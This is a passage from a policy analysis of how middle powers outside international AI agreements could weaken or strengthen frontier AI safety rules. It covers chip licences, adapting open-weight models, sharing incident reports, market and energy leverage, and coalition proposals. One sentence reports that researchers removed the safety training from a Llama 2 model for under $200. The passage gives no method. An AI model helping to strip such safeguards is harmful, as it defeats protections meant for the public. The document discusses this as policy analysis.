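Governments could attach safety conditions to the same licences. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only states with certified rules on frontier AI should be able to import advanced chips. This would give a holdout a strong reason to adopt rules. It would also divide states into those that control a technology and those that must qualify for it, a division India has long objected to in the nuclear order.

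### Building on open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, lets anyone run and alter the model. A middle power can therefore build on a strong model without the computing needed to train one, as G42 and Abu Dhabi's AI university did when they made K2 Think from Alibaba's Qwen. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* counts 185 government-backed AI projects worldwide, most of them for infrastructure such as data centres and the rest for models and data.

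Altering a model can also mean removing its safeguards. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

Very little stops a state outside the rules from adapting a published model. Chip controls restrict access to computing power, but adapting a model takes far less of it than training one. The Biden administration's January 2025 rules created an export category for the weights of some advanced models but excluded published ones. A November 2026 rule abolished the category, according to Morrison Foerster.

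The model a holdout starts with is the main limit on the danger. Adapting it can remove safeguards and improve particular skills, but is unlikely to turn a mediocre model into a frontier one. American and Chinese developers have much more influence over this risk than Abu Dhabi does, because they decide which strong models to publish. If they all agreed to test models before publishing them and to hold back the dangerous ones, a middle power could undermine the agreement only by training a comparable model itself.

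Among developers in states outside the rules, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute is the most likely to undermine an international AI safety agreement, but its recent models have been far too small to do so.

### Withholding incidents and test results

Governments can learn from one another's AI accidents much as aviation authorities do, by sharing reports and changing their rules. Six governments signed the Paris Call of November 2026, in which they promised to share alerts about serious incidents. A state that did not sign could keep quiet about a theft of model weights from a data centre on its territory or about a cyberattack that used AI.

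There is little evidence that states are deliberately refusing to cooperate. India, Brazil and the Gulf states are outside the international network of AI safety institutes, but the network does not require its members to report accidents. These states also have few test results to withhold. American and Chinese companies build the leading models, so the most important information about what those models can do comes from the companies and from the institutes they give access to.

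Military AI is different because only the army that used a system has the records, and outside controls on chips or exports cannot force it to hand them over. If an Israeli or Indian munition attacked the wrong target, other governments might see the damage but would not know whether the software, the crew or the intelligence had failed. A system for sharing incident reports could still help the states that took part, but they would learn little from the armies that stayed out, including some with the most combat experience.

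### How middle powers could strengthen the rules

The same states could also make safety rules more effective. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a place that has no frontier developer but can still influence how companies deploy models and what they must demonstrate. The strongest evidence for that influence comes from the EU. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed its code of practice for general-purpose models, which includes a chapter on safety, but Meta refused. Meta had also withheld some models from Europe in 2024, so a company that dislikes a market's rules may withhold its products there.

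India has a market large enough to try the same thing. In February 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called India the company's second-largest market. India's government could refuse to buy a model until its developer had shared the results of safety tests. This would put little burden on Indian developers, but the government has preferred to rely on voluntary measures.

The Gulf's advantage is that it can supply energy quickly. A one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* (2026), so a company should be willing to pay at least double American electricity prices to open a year sooner. The study ranks the United States and the UAE as the most competitive locations, largely because projects move fastest there.

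Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that middle powers host data centres in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. The developer would benefit by depending less on its own government. A host could also ask for the right to test those models, but so far the Gulf states have mainly asked for chips and investment. Their bargaining position is weaker than the electricity figures suggest, because Washington can block chip exports and because data centres abroad may attract attacks from adversaries, a risk raised in Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. Iranian drones have already hit Amazon's sites in the UAE.

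Skilled people are harder to use as leverage because they can move abroad. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers per head, according to Stanford HAI, but neither has a frontier developer. Governments can still employ skilled people to test models. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading American models and publishes much of what it finds, though it depends on the companies for access.

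### Proposals for joint action, and the objections

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would have middle powers combine these advantages. *Public AI is the new multilateralism* (Taylor and Tan, 2025) proposes that governments develop AI together, as European states built Airbus to compete with Boeing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes a similar partnership of what it calls "bridge powers".

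Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, prefers small groups of countries with complementary strengths to self-sufficiency. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also rejects self-sufficiency. It argues that middle powers need enough capacity and choice of suppliers to bargain, and that their best opportunity is in AI for industry and machines.

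Most of these plans aim to reduce dependence on American and Chinese companies, with safety at most a secondary aim. A joint laboratory would add another developer to the race. It could set a good example by testing its models thoroughly and publishing the results, or it could cut corners to catch up. Taylor and Tan praise Apertus, an open Swiss model supported by a coalition of laboratories and cloud providers. An open model makes outside research easier, but its makers cannot recall it if someone finds a dangerous capability. Coalitions that plan to publish strong models would need to decide in advance what to withhold.

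The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, argues that a country that wants a sovereign strategy has to compete at the frontier and that anything less is "sovereignty theatre". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* reports that he has also argued that middle powers' attempts to constrain frontier developers through domestic regulation were always marginal and are now counterproductive. His argument is strong for states seeking independence, because they have so little of the world's computing power. Safety rules need less, because a market or a data centre host only has to make compliance cheaper for a company than leaving. The European code suggests that this is possible when the requirements are modest.

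These governments want different things from Washington, which is a more serious problem for joint bargaining. India and the UAE have joined the Pax Silica pact, while Brazil is outside it and now needs licences for chips. If a coalition set conditions on American companies, each member would have a reason to drop them in return for better terms. This is the free-riding problem from Barrett's model, and here the United States could reward the first state to leave.

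Limits on frontier AI itself would need the participation of the two leading powers, the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a plan from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would have them lead a coalition that capped the size of training runs and verified the caps by tracking chips. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares this to a defensive alliance of former rivals facing a common threat, rather than to a non-proliferation treaty. Middle powers would matter to such a plan mainly as hosts of data centres, because a centre that inspectors could not enter might hide a forbidden training run.

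### Which rules one holdout can defeat

| Rule | Could one middle power outside it defeat it? |
|---|---|
| Members will not use weapons that select people as targets | No |
| Nobody will supply such weapons to armed groups | Yes, if it makes them or can pass them on |
| Developers must test models before selling them in a market | No |
| No developer will publish the weights of a dangerous model | Only if it can train or obtain one |
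| No training run may exceed a set size | Only if it has enough chips |
| Governments will share reports of incidents | No, but others will not learn about its own incidents |

The table counts a rule as defeated if the holdout can cause the outcome the rule is meant to prevent, even when every other state obeys. A weapons supplier such as Israel, Türkiye or the UAE could already defeat a ban on arming militias. It could not defeat a limit on what members' own armies do. But if a rival bought weapons from the holdout, a member might leave the agreement, as some states left the landmine ban.

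None of the holdouts could undermine frontier AI safety alone today, because they lack the computing power to train a leading model and the United States can refuse them chips. This protection depends on American policy, which changed three times between January 2025 and November 2026, and on the cost of training a dangerously capable model, which falls as algorithms and chips improve. A limit on the size of training runs would have to tighten over time, or a country with a few tens of thousands of chips could eventually train a model that the limit was meant to prevent. The UAE and Saudi Arabia each have permission to buy that many.
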